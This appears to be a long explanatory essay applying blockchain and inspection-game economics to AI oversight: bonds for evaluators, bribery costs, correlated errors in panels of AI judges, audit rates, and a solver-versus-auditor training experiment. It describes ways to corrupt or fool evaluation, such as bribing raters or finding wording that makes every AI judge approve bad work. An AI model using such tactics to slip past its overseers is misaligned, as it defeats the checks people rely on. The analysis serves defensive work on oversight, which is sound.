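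The blockchain project Qubic's 2025 campaign against the cryptocurrency Monero shows how hard it can be to estimate G. Qubic announced a "51% takeover" of Monero, but Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, traced its blocks and found that it averaged 23% of Monero's mining, with a few hours-long bursts of around 50%. Qubic held back some of its blocks and released them later to make other miners' work worthless, a tactic that can earn a miner more than its fair share. Over the main periods of the campaign and the gaps between them, Qubic got 11,045 blocks into the ledger, 4% fewer than the 11,505 it could have expected from honest mining.

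Someone who counted only mining rewards would have concluded that Qubic had no reason to attack. Lee and Kim suggest that it may have wanted the publicity. If so, the benefit didn't show up in the price of its own token, which fell 43% between the start of August and mid-October, while Monero's fell 1%. Qubic never held a lasting majority, so we can't tell from this episode how Monero's price would respond to a successful double-spending attack.

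### Which parts of AI oversight resemble a blockchain

Budish limits his result to systems that anyone can join anonymously. He contrasts them with a company that runs its own database on several servers. The company decides who may operate the servers, so an attacker can't gain control of the database merely by briefly outspending the company.

Most AI oversight is closer to the company database. A developer knows who reviews its monitoring alerts, can limit what each reviewer sees, and can dismiss or sue anyone who cheats. Suppose a reviewer earns $600 a day and would lose $300,000 in future pay if caught taking a bribe. With a 20% chance of being caught, the reviewer would want a bribe of at least $60,000, or 100 days' pay. The developer doesn't have to spend $60,000 a day to get this protection, because the reviewer risks losing future pay as well as a day's wages.

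Defences can also be more cost-effective than Budish's equations imply. A miner's defence costs about as much as the attack it prevents, but modern cryptography costs far more to break than to use. A developer can attach a digital signature to every monitoring alert for almost nothing, and an attacker who wants to alter an alert unnoticed then has to steal the signing key. The developer still has to keep paying to update its defences as AI makes new attacks cheaper, but this cost doesn't have to double whenever G does.

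The blockchain comparison fits best where strangers supply the judgements. Anyone can vote on Arena, a careful attacker's votes look like honest ones, and a person caught voting falsely may lose little more than an account. But Arena differs from Bitcoin in two ways that affect the budget.

Arena's scores draw on past votes, so an attacker targeting an established model has to outweigh months of honest votes. A new model has no such history, so its early scores are much easier to move. Arena's voters come for free access to the models, not for a reward, so equation 1 doesn't apply. The operator gets honest votes cheaply, but it can't expect more of them when the ranking becomes more valuable to rig. If G grows tenfold and the number of voters stays the same, the defence becomes weaker relative to the prize.

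Paying anonymous raters creates a different problem because the pay can subsidise an attack, as block rewards subsidise a majority attack. Suppose a company pays 50 cents for each comparison of two AI answers, and an attacker uses a language model to produce plausible ratings for 5 cents each. The attacker makes 45 cents on every rating and can slant only the few that matter to a client. C is then negative, and raising the pay to attract more honest raters makes the attack more profitable.

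Bribing a crowd can also be surprisingly cheap. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) studies bribes to miners who would all lose future income if an attack succeeded. A small miner's decision hardly affects whether the attack succeeds, so the miner will accept a bribe much smaller than the income they would lose.

The same reasoning could apply to raters. Suppose 1,000 people each expect to earn another $500 from a rating service, which would close if a scandal destroyed its reputation. Compensating a majority of 501 for the full loss would cost $250,500. But if each rater believes that taking part raises the chance of a successful attack by only one percentage point, each expects to lose only $5 by doing so, and bribing all 501 would cost about $2,500. This assumes the raters trust the briber to pay and have no scruples about the job. Under those conditions,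 spreading the work among more strangers can reduce C. A personal penalty, such as losing a bond, avoids the problem because each rater who is caught pays it whatever the others do.

An operator can make an open system more like the company database by checking raters' identities, holding back their pay until it has checked some of their work, or admitting only people it has vetted. These measures cost money and reduce raters' privacy, and they may leave a smaller and less representative group of raters. An organisation that uses a leaderboard for a high-stakes decision could instead leave the public ranking open and base its own decision on a small panel of identified raters under contract. A false first place on the public ranking would then be worth less, so the operator would need to spend less to protect the ranking.

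## Requiring deposits and using several evaluators

A developer can hold a small panel of identified evaluators responsible more easily than an anonymous crowd, but someone can still bribe its members. Requiring deposits makes bribery more expensive, because an evaluator who gives a false verdict may forfeit the deposit. Honest evaluators get their money back, so deposits cost far less than the continuous payments in Budish's argument. How large the deposit must be depends on how many evaluators the briber must bribe and how likely a false verdict is to be discovered.

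### What it costs to buy a verdict

As Sun and colleagues point out, an evaluator who has posted no bond can lose only future work. If a new evaluator expects $2,000 in profit from future jobs, a developer can buy its approval for $2,000, whether the approval is worth $10,000 or $10 million. An established evaluator has more to lose, but the bribe needed still doesn't rise with the stakes of a particular job. ERC-8183, a draft standard they examined, lets the client choose the evaluator and requires no deposit. A client who acts as its own evaluator can reject good work without bribing anyone.

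With bonds, a briber also has to cover each evaluator's expected loss. As before, t is the number of approvals needed, b the size of each bond and q the probability that a false approval costs an evaluator the bond, and bribery is unprofitable if

b > G/(t·q).

If a false verdict is worth $100,000, three evaluators must approve it, and each has a 50% chance of losing its bond, then each bond must exceed $100,000/(3 × 0.5), or about $66,700.

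| Approvals needed, t | Chance of losing the bond, q | Bond per evaluator | Total for the approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | $66,700 | $200,000 |
| 6 | 50% | $33,300 | $200,000 |
| 3 | 90% | $37,000 | $111,000 |
| 3 | 10% | $333,300 | $1 million |

Better detection reduces the total deposit required, whereas requiring more approvals only splits it among more evaluators. The panel as a whole has to deposit more than the table shows, because nobody knows in advance which members will approve a result. If any three of five members can approve it, all five need a $66,700 bond, for a total of about $333,000.

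The result rests on a long list of assumptions:

- The system picks the panel at random from evaluators who have already posted bonds, and approval takes more than one vote but not all of them.
- Each bond backs only one job.
- Every false approval carries at least the probability q of losing the whole bond within the period the job allows, even if the attack fails for lack of other votes.
- The attacker and any accomplices can't recover the forfeited money.
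- Honest evaluators always reject bad work, and they keep their bonds.
- A false approval earns no extra fee and saves no effort.
- Evaluators care only about their expected income, and a dollar later is worth as much to them as a dollar now.
- The briber can make a binding promise to pay.
- An attacker who wants to place its own evaluators on the panel must fund their bonds before the selection.
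- The attacker gains no more than the payment that depends on the verdict.

Several of these are doubtful for AI evaluations. An evaluator who approves a model without running the tests saves a lot of work. If that work would have cost each evaluator $5,000, each will accept a bribe $5,000 smaller, so the three bribes cost $85,000 instead of $100,000 and the attacker makes $15,000. The gain from a false pass can also far exceed any payment that depends on the verdict.

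Reusing a bond across jobs is worse, because each evaluator can lose it only once. If the same three evaluators each pledge one $66,700 bond for ten jobs, an attacker could corrupt all ten verdicts for about $200,000 and gain $1 million, even if all three were certain to lose their bonds. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a deposit scheme for prediction markets that adds up the protection each voter's stake must provide across markets. A voter with a $100,000 stake could be the sole backer of one market that needs $60,000 of protection, but not of two at once.

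Conditional bribes can also cost less than the formula suggests. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) describes a briber who promises voters slightly more than the honest reward, but pays only those who end up in the minority. If everyone accepts, no one is in the minority and the briber owes nothing.

### When evaluators make the same mistakes

A bond gives evaluators a reason not to lie, but honest evaluators can still be wrong. A panel can outvote a mistaken member only if the other members don't make the same mistake. Correlation, ρ, measures the overlap. It is 0 if one evaluator's errors are unrelated to another's and 1 if they always err together. For n equally accurate evaluators with the same correlation between every pair, the effective number is

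n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine evaluators with a correlation of ρ = 0.4 count as 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent evaluators. Adding more never raises this number above 1/ρ, which here is 2.5.

Sun and colleagues use this to bound how often a majority can be wrong. Let e be each evaluator's error rate, which must be below one-half, and count ties as errors. Then

σ² = e(1 − e)/n_eff

and the probability of a wrong majority is at most

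σ²/(σ² + (½ − e)²).

If each of the nine evaluators is wrong 10% of the time, σ² is 0.042 and the bound is about 21%, a loose ceiling that is higher than a single evaluator's error rate. But the paper also constructs a panel whose majority is wrong at least ρ·e of the time, however many members it has. For example, if all the members copy one answer on 40% of cases and judge independently on the rest, and the shared answer is wrong 10% of the time, then copying makes the whole panel wrong on 0.4 × 10% = 4% of cases.

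| Evaluators | Effective number | Majority error if independent | Majority error in the copying example | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.8% | 5.7% | 25% |
| 9 | 2.1 | 0.09% | 4.1% | 21% |
| 25 | 2.4 | Below 0.001% | 4.0% | 19% |

Another panel with the same correlation might have a lower error rate than the one in the copying example, but knowing only e, ρ and the panel's size isn't enough to guarantee a rate below 4%.

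To estimate the risk of false approvals, a defender has to measure both e and ρ on bad work. If one submission in ten is bad, an evaluator who approves 40% of the bad ones and makes no other mistakes is still right 96% of the time. An attacker who submits only bad work would get 40% of it approved by that evaluator.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use several AI models to grade another model's answers, partly in the hope that the graders' errors will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. It compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models.

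All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which should have happened less than once if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on about 94%. Some of the items were ambiguous, and "wrong" here means disagreeing with most of the 100 people. Using only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.9. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to roughly 4 to 6 independent judges on tasks like these.

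Changing the prompt adds even less independence between judges than changing the model. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

Better models don't necessarily make more varied mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The models chose the better answer 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent evaluators. Their majority vote was wrong 6.7% of the time, not much better than the 8% average for a single model.

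A panel of six frontier models and five weaker ones had an effective number of 3.8, compared with 1.9 for the six alone. Yet its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, less often than that of the three frontier models. The effective number is therefore a poor guide to choosing a panel, and is more useful for showing that 11 matching verdicts are not 11 separate pieces of evidence.

Sun and colleagues found that adding a second evaluator can help very little. They asked models to approve or reject 120 answers that people had rated for helpfulness, 72 of them below the pass mark. Qwen3.5 9B wrongly approved 19 of the 72. When the researchers also required approval from Gemma 4 E4B, 17 of the 19 were still approved, and the other two were rejected only because Gemma gave no usable verdict. Adding a third model reduced the wrong approvals to 13 if all three had to approve, but raised them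 to 34 under majority rule. Many of the small models in the test were inaccurate, so shared errors explain only part of these results.

### Fooling the panel instead of bribing it

The number of evaluators an attacker must bribe can differ from the number that make independent mistakes. Three companies that use the same AI judge make the same mistakes, but an attacker has to bribe all three. If one contractor runs three very different judges, their errors may vary, but bribing that contractor could corrupt them all.

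An attacker can either buy votes or induce errors, and by the usual rule the cheaper channel sets C. Suppose deposits raise the cost of bribing a panel to $100,000, but an attacker can spend $10,000 to find wording that makes every AI judge on the panel approve a bad answer. If the operator increases each deposit from $66,700 to $667,000, bribery will cost $1 million, but the attacker can still induce the error for $10,000. Sun and colleagues prove that, in general, larger deposits can't raise the cost of corrupting a panel above the cost of inducing a shared error, with both costs divided by the chance of success.

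Larger bonds might help indirectly by giving evaluators a reason to find and fix their own weaknesses. But the operator can't assume evaluators will do this, and would probably do better to spend the money on a different kind of evaluator. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which mistakes the evaluators share. An operator could also include examples designed to fool them.

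The proof covers attackers who only bribe or only deceive, but an attacker might do both. For example, a panel might require approval from two AI judges based on the same model and one human. If the $10,000 trick fools both AI judges and the human accepts a $33,000 bribe, the attack costs $43,000, less than half the price of three bribes.

### The Ukraine mineral dispute

Polymarket has used deposits and voting to settle bets worth billions of dollars. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, and anyone who disagrees can post an equal bond to challenge it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that only about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Disputes go to people who hold tokens issued by UMA, a separate blockchain project. These holders deposit their tokens to vote, and each vote counts in proportion to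 the deposit. The design is meant to ensure that buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote costs more than any possible profit.

In March 2025, bettors had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. According to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025), the market's estimated chance of a "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March. Ukraine had not agreed to a deal, but the token holders' vote settled the bet as "yes".

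Suspicion fell on an account that had voted "yes" and was one of the five largest depositors, with more than 1.3 million UMA tokens. Polymarket Guide says a winning vote needs 5 million tokens, so the account, with only about a quarter of that, couldn't have won alone. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* reports that the biggest winner made just over $55,000 and the biggest loser lost about $73,000. Polymarket refused to pay refunds. It acknowledged that the bet had settled too early but defended the voting process, according to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025).

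The tokens would have cost more than $2 million to buy, but the owner still had them after the vote, so that price was not the cost of an attack for $55,000. As of the system's launch, UMA's *dvm 2.0* lists a penalty of 0.1% of the deposit for each incorrect or missed vote, which is $2,000 on $2 million. The majority decides which votes are correct, so the winning side pays nothing. The owner's main risk was a fall in the token's price. A 3% fall would have cost $60,000, more than the biggest winner's profit, but such a fall need not be related to what an attacker gains from a particular bet. It is also unclear whether the owner had bet on the outcome.

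An attacker would need fewer people than the large number of token holders suggested. *Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) found that the five largest accounts held 45.6% of the votes, and the 13 largest held more than the 65% needed to win. Proposals can also be concentrated. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) found that 89 accounts proposed outcomes in November 2025 under a later, managed version of UMA's system, and one of them made 45% of the proposals.

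Liu and colleagues would let anyone who posts a bond appeal a vote to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could confiscate the deposits behind a wrong result and use them to compensate the victims. Their scheme accepts a dispute only if corrupting the vote would put at least as much money at risk as the attacker could gain. With a 65% threshold, a market that offers a gain of $650,000 needs $1 million in deposits. They tested this requirement on 3,029 disputed Polymarket bets, using the total value of open bets as the possible gain. UMA's total deposits would have been too small for 24 of them. The guarantee also assumes that someone appeals every corrupt result and that the reviewer always rules correctly, which amounts to setting q at 100%.

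### When honest evaluators lose their deposits

Under UMA's rules, a token holder who correctly voted that Ukraine had not agreed to a deal would have paid the penalty for an incorrect vote. Voters who expect this may follow a large holder instead of the evidence, especially if they can see how that holder has voted. UMA helps prevent this by keeping votes hidden until voting closes, but an honest minority still pays the penalty after the count.

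A 0.1% penalty is small, but losing a $66,700 bond could ruin an independent evaluator. If an honest evaluator would lose the bond to a mistaken ruling on one job in a hundred, the expected loss is $667 a job. Locking up the money for six months at 8% a year costs about $2,700 more. The evaluator would have to charge about $3,300 extra per job to cover both, which is affordable when the verdict is worth $100,000.

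Deposits are much less affordable in the earlier release example, where a false pass was worth $15 million. With the same t and q, each deposit would have to be $10 million. On the same assumptions, wrongful penalties and locked-up money would cost each evaluator about $500,000 a job, more than the $300,000 fee for the whole evaluation. Few evaluators could raise the deposit. An insurer could post it, but the evaluator would then have little to lose by cheating unless the insurer could make the evaluator repay the money.

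Bonds can also make evaluators too cautious. Sun and colleagues warn that penalising false approvals but not false rejections may encourage evaluators to reject good work. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a model is safe, and a false approval has a 50% chance of costing it $66,700. Approving the model carries an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.5 × $66,700, or about $3,300, while rejecting it carries none, so an evaluator that cares only about money rejects it. If a false rejection had the same chance of the same penalty, the expected penalty for rejecting would be about $30,000 and the evaluator would approve the model.

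An overseer who wants the evaluator to be somewhat cautious could set the penalty for a false rejection at one-ninth of the penalty for a false approval, or about $7,400. The evaluator would then approve a model only if it was more than 90% sure the model should pass. But the lower penalty also makes it cheaper for a rival to bribe evaluators to reject a model falsely. On a five-member panel that needs three approvals, a rival could block a model by bribing three members, for a total of only about $11,000.

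Evaluators who feel safer rejecting work need some check on their rejections. Sun and colleagues suggest compensation, affordable appeals or another way to verify the work. They tested the last option on tasks where a program could check the answer. Only 8 of 16 correct submissions were paid when a designated evaluator controlled payment. All 16 were paid when the workers could run the checking program themselves, and none of 12 incorrect submissions was accepted.

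No program can settle a dispute about what a question means. In 2025 bettors traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes how people proposed and disputed both answers before UMA's voters settled on "no". Some traders complained that decisions were subjective and centralised, while UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases from their scheme because a penalty for departing from the correct answer makes no sense when no correct answer exists.

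AI judges don't solve this problem. Wen and colleagues found that the best of five models agreed with UMA's final decision in 89.6% of 259 disputes. But they treated the vote as the right answer, so a model would have scored a point for matching a corrupt or arbitrary decision.

Many verdicts about AI have the same weakness, because two honest experts can see the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release. An evaluator could instead stake its bond on narrower claims, for example that it tested the version named in its report, ran every test it listed and graded the answers by the published rules. It would also have to keep the transcripts and a digital fingerprint of the model. Sun and colleagues point out that a bare record of approval can look the same for good and bad work, and without evidence to tell them apart, nobody can justify taking the bond.

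## Choosing how often to audit and how much to penalise

A bond deters an evaluator only if someone is likely to discover a false verdict. Whoever runs the pipeline therefore has to choose the share of results to recheck together with the penalty for a false verdict.

Becker's 1968 account of crime gives the simplest rule. Suppose that cheating costs nothing, always works, and leaves the cheat with the gain even after an audit exposes it. Cheating then doesn't pay if

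p·d·F ≥ G.

This is the earlier inequality with C set to 0 and s to 1. If a false result is worth $10,000 to a cheat, a recheck finds 80% of false results and the penalty is $20,000, the evaluator has to recheck at least 10,000/(0.8 × 20,000) = 62.5% of results. If the cheat must also return the $10,000, being caught costs $30,000 and rechecking about 42% is enough.

### Why rare checks look cheap

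Suppose the evaluator produces 1,000 results a year and each recheck costs $500. If cheats keep their gains, the same level of deterrence can cost very different amounts.

| Penalty | Audit rate needed | Yearly cost of rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 62.5% | $312,500 |
| $200,000 | 6.25% | $31,250 |
| $2 million | 0.625% | $3,125 |

The saving looks almost free, since announcing a heavier penalty costs little. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, do a similar calculation for India's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees for poor safeguards. They assume that a company could save 100 million rupees a year by ignoring the law, and that a scandal would cost it 1 billion in lost reputation on top of the fine. The company should then obey if there is more than a 2.9% chance that a breach happens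 and the regulator discovers and punishes it. They conclude that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the fine, which is already large.

The first limit on this approach is the cheat's wealth. A contractor with $50,000 to lose can't pay $2 million, so the evaluator needs an audit rate of 25% whatever penalty the contract sets, and rechecks cost $125,000 a year. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), which models people who fake information to get a loan or a job, caps the penalty for this reason.

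Even the 25% rate works only if the rechecks are prompt. A contractor who falsifies 20 results before anyone looks gains $200,000 and can lose only $50,000. If the evaluator rechecks each result before assigning the next and dismisses anyone it catches, a contractor who falsifies every result submits five on average before being dismissed. The average gain is then $50,000, which the penalty cancels out.

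Mistaken accusations are another limit. Suppose 1% of rechecks wrongly find cheating in honest work. With the $20,000 penalty, about six honest contractors a year are wrongly penalised. With the $200,000 penalty, one is wrongly penalised every 19 months or so. The yearly total is $125,000 in both cases, but the larger penalty may bankrupt someone. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checking. They also find that auditing does the most good at the lowest rate that deters cheating. Beyond that rate, extra audits cost money and produce more false accusations without deterring anyone else.

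A severe penalty may also do little to convince people that anyone is checking. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One player could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross, knowing the penalty but not the probability of detection, which another player had chosen. When a person set the penalty, rather than a computer drawing it at random, higher penalties came with more monitoring, but the potential takers didn't expect this. Their average estimate of the detection probability was only about three percentage points higher at the largest penalty than at the smallest, and individual estimates were off by more than 30 percentage points on average.

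Larger penalties reduced taking in the experiment, so they are worth having, but they didn't make people think that detection was more likely. An evaluator that audits a quarter of its results should therefore publish that rate and the number of rechecks it has completed.

### Matching audit rates to gains

An evaluator that rechecks every kind of result at the same rate will usually check some too little and others too much. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, by Das, Yu and Zhang, shows how to set the rates separately. The overseer announces an audit rate for each kind of claim, and people then decide what to claim.

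In the paper's main example, one type of person can honestly claim a payment of 1 and the other a payment of 2. Suppose these are contractors who run simple tests for $1,000 and hard tests for $2,000. A contractor who has run a simple test could bill for a hard one, but would pay a $4,000 penalty if an audit exposed the lie. If p is the probability of an audit, lying brings in $2,000 − p × $4,000 on average, while honesty brings in $1,000. The two are equal at p = 0.25. Nobody gains by falsely claiming the lower payment, so auditing those claims would be a waste.

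The relevant gain is the extra $1,000, not the whole $2,000. If a very hard test paid $5,000, with an $8,000 penalty for a false claim, a contractor who had run a simple test could gain $4,000 by lying. The overseer would then have to audit half of those claims, because the heavier penalty doesn't fully offset the larger gain. These rates assume that audits always expose a false claim. If they exposed only 80%, the required rates would be about 31% for the $2,000 claims and 63% for the $5,000 claims.

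In the paper's two-type example, contractors are indifferent between honesty and lying at an audit rate of exactly 25%, and the paper assumes that they then do whatever is worst for the overseer. A simple test billed honestly is worth $3,000 to the overseer, a hard test billed honestly is worth $4,000, and a simple test billed as a hard one is worth nothing. Half the contractors are of each type, and an audit costs $1,000. If everyone claims to have run a hard test, the overseer nets $250 per claim at the 25% rate. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the overseer nets almost $1,875 per claim.

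An overseer should therefore audit somewhat more than the calculation requires. At a 30% audit rate, the net value is $1,850, so the extra auditing costs about $25 per claim. Auditing less than required would cost more than $1,600. The margin should be larger when the overseer is unsure of the adversary's gain or the detection probability.

The paper also considers an overseer with a fixed audit budget. In the example with 1,000 contractors, a budget of 250 audits or fewer can't rule out an outcome in which every contractor claims to have run a hard test. The overseer could then audit at most a quarter of the claims, and no single contractor would gain by becoming honest.

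With slightly more than 250 audits, the overseer can rule out this outcome by basing the number of audits it does on the number of claims. If 500 contractors claim the higher payment, as expected, it audits just over a quarter of those claims, or about 126. If more do, it uses all its audits on them. The overseer rarely needs the other half of its capacity, but without it, contractors who expected everyone else to lie would lie too. An AI evaluator could get this spare capacity by contracting an outside firm to do extra rechecks at short notice.

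The right audit rate also depends on the cost of the honest alternative. In an example from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, an applicant can qualify for a loan worth 1 by earning a credential for 0.6, faking a report of assets for 0.2 or faking proof of income for 0.3. An applicant caught faking ends up 2 worse off than one who gets the loan. If the lender audits assets and income 5% of the time, the expected cost is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 for faking assets and 0.4 for faking income, so the applicant fakes the assets. At an audit rate of 40%, those costs rise to 1.0 and 1.1, so the applicant earns the credential.

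The lender could audit much less, since rates of 20% on assets and 15% on income would be enough to make faking no cheaper than honesty. If it didn't audit income, the applicant would fake that instead. The lender could also make the credential easier to earn. If the credential cost 0.4, the required audit rates would fall to 10% and 5%. An AI developer can similarly give its graders enough time to finish their work properly, so that they gain less by making up the last few grades.

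Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that when people differ in how much they would lose if caught, the best single audit rate deters only some of them. That may be acceptable for small billing frauds. But a test for dangerous capabilities needs a rate that deters every plausible cheater, because one false pass could do great harm.

### Overseers who can't commit

So far the overseer has announced an audit rate and kept to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. Keeping to the rate is hard because if everyone is honest, the audits find nothing, and a manager looking for savings will be tempted to cut them.

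The inspection game describes what happens when the overseer can't commit. Let k be the cost of an audit and r the value to the auditor of catching a cheat. If everyone is honest, auditing is a waste of money. If nobody audits, cheating pays. And if cheating is common, auditing becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides act unpredictably, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. Allowing for audits that miss some cheating, these rates are

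share of results falsified = k/(d·r)

audit rate = G/(d·F).

The penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate. The table uses the earlier figures of $500 for a recheck, 80% detection, a $10,000 gain and a $50,000 penalty, and assumes that catching a cheat is worth $10,000 to the auditor.

| Change | Audit rate | Results falsified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 6.25% |
| Penalty doubles to $100,000 | 12.5% | 6.25% |
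| Gain doubles to $20,000 | 50% | 6.25% |
| Recheck cost halves to $250 | 25% | 3.1% |
| Value of a catch doubles to $20,000 | 25% | 3.1% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 20% | 5% |

Doubling the penalty makes cheating unprofitable at first, but the auditor then finds fewer cheats and audits less, until cheating is as common as before. The evaluator saves money on audits, but its results are no more reliable. To reduce cheating, it has to make audits cheaper, more accurate or more rewarding for the auditor.

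In this model, an overseer who could commit to auditing 26% of results would deter all cheating. That is barely more than the 25% audit rate that leaves one result in 16 false. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* proves that a heavier penalty can only help an overseer who can commit, because the overseer can reduce the audit rate in proportion and keep everyone's incentives the same. An AI developer could make its commitment credible by paying an outside firm in advance for a fixed number of audits and letting a public random draw select the cases.

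### An AI solver and an AI auditor

Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to two AI models in training. A solver answers questions and an auditor decides which answers to challenge. The solver's training rewards are r_A for an answer that passes an audit or escapes one, and r_M, which is lower, for a bad answer that an audit exposes. It also gets an extra benefit, Ω, from giving a bad answer, because training often favours answers that merely look convincing. The auditor receives r_catch for exposing a bad answer, pays r_audit for every audit, and loses r_fp for challenging a good answer. In equilibrium,

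share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

audit rate = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

The second formula is the gain from a bad answer divided by the penalty for getting caught. Suppose the gain, Ω, is 2 and the penalty, the gap between r_A and r_M, is 4, so the auditor checks half the answers. If r_catch is 10, r_audit is 1 and r_fp is 2, then 9/12 = 75% of answers are good. Doubling the solver's penalty to 8 halves the audit rate to 25% but leaves the share of good answers at 75%. Doubling r_catch to 20 raises that share to 86%.

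Training is not guaranteed to reach these rates, because the equilibrium is generally unstable. The researchers therefore propose changing the rewards during training to keep most answers good while the auditor makes few challenges.

They tested the idea on programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small open model. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor saw the program and either wrote a test it expected the program to fail or let the program through. The researchers then checked whether the program was correct using a separate set of tests. Their value scale gave 1 point for a correct program, 0.5 for a wrong one that the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program that got through. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had scored well on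 this scale but still trying the others.

The researchers compared this method with three others: a fixed reward based only on correctness, a more detailed fixed reward, and training the solver alone for the same total number of steps. They counted every wrong program as a "hallucination" and reported hallucinations as a share of all attempts, including those where the solver declined to answer.

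| Method | Hallucinations after training |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Detailed fixed reward | 59.8% |
| Fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The rate fell from 61.9% before the changing rewards took effect to a final 28.6%, which is 52% below the best alternative. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, the rate was 56.75%, which is 32% below the 84% for the fixed correctness reward.

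Part of the improvement came from answering less often. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards was right more often when it answered, but it solved fewer problems overall than the one trained with the fixed correctness reward. It also scored below the original model on a version of the researchers' own value scale. The researchers ran each method only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance, and programming is unusually easy to check.

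The experiment is also weak evidence about deliberate subversion. Every wrong program counted as a hallucination, whatever the cause, and most were probably ordinary mistakes. The researchers use "incentive" to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, not that a model weighs rewards and risks. The solver had no secret goal and wasn't told to slip a flaw past the auditor. The main comparisons also don't isolate the effect of a larger penalty, so they don't test the prediction that a larger penalty would only reduce auditing, or show whether AI systems respond to penalties outside training.

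### How people play the inspection game

People don't adjust as fully as the theory assumes. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play an inspection game for money over 30 rounds. Half of them could steal from one another, gaining 5 points per theft. The others could spend 5 points to inspect someone and received 10 if they caught a thief. The punishment was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds in each of two experiments, one starting with the low punishment and the other with the high one.

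| Punishment | Thefts, predicted | Thefts, observed | Inspections, predicted | Inspections, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 50% | 54–66% and 64–72% | 83% | 48–56% and 54–64% |
| 25 points | 50% | 33–46% and 44–52% | 20% | 31–40% and 42–56% |

The larger punishment reduced inspections, but by much less than the theory predicts. Thefts fell too, because inspectors kept inspecting. Simulated players whose decisions were about half random behaved similarly. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational.

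This is somewhat reassuring for a developer with human auditors, but the participants played for small sums over a short session. A finance department that reviews the audit budget every year may behave more as the theory predicts, especially after several years in which the audits have found nothing. An AI auditor trained to maximise its reward might too.

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) also found in *Encouraging Compliance* that fines deter misconduct. For their version of the game, the standard theory predicts that fines deter misconduct but bonuses for good behaviour encourage it. If an employer has to pay a bonus whenever an inspection finds good work, inspections become more expensive and the employer does fewer of them. *Bankers, beware*, a research briefing on the experiment, reports that bonuses did not get people to work harder, and that employers and workers together earned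 19% more with fines than with bonuses.

A fine can reduce cheating even in theory if the inspector receives some of it, because the fine then raises r as well as F. In the earlier example, giving the audit team 20% of a $50,000 penalty would double the value of a catch from $10,000 to $20,000 and halve the share of false results to 3.1%. But the team would also profit from false accusations, so someone else should confirm each finding before the contractor pays.

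Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulate people who copy whoever is doing better, and find a more complicated result. In small populations, chance can eliminate either crime or honesty. Very high penalties and penalties only slightly larger than the gain usually eliminated crime, while moderate penalties carried the most risk. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the penalty stopped mattering, and crime that began below k/r, the level at which inspections break even, took over the whole population. The simulated inspectors could only copy one another, whereas real organisations can restart an audit programme they have dropped, so this is a warning against neglecting audits and not a reason to choose small penalties.

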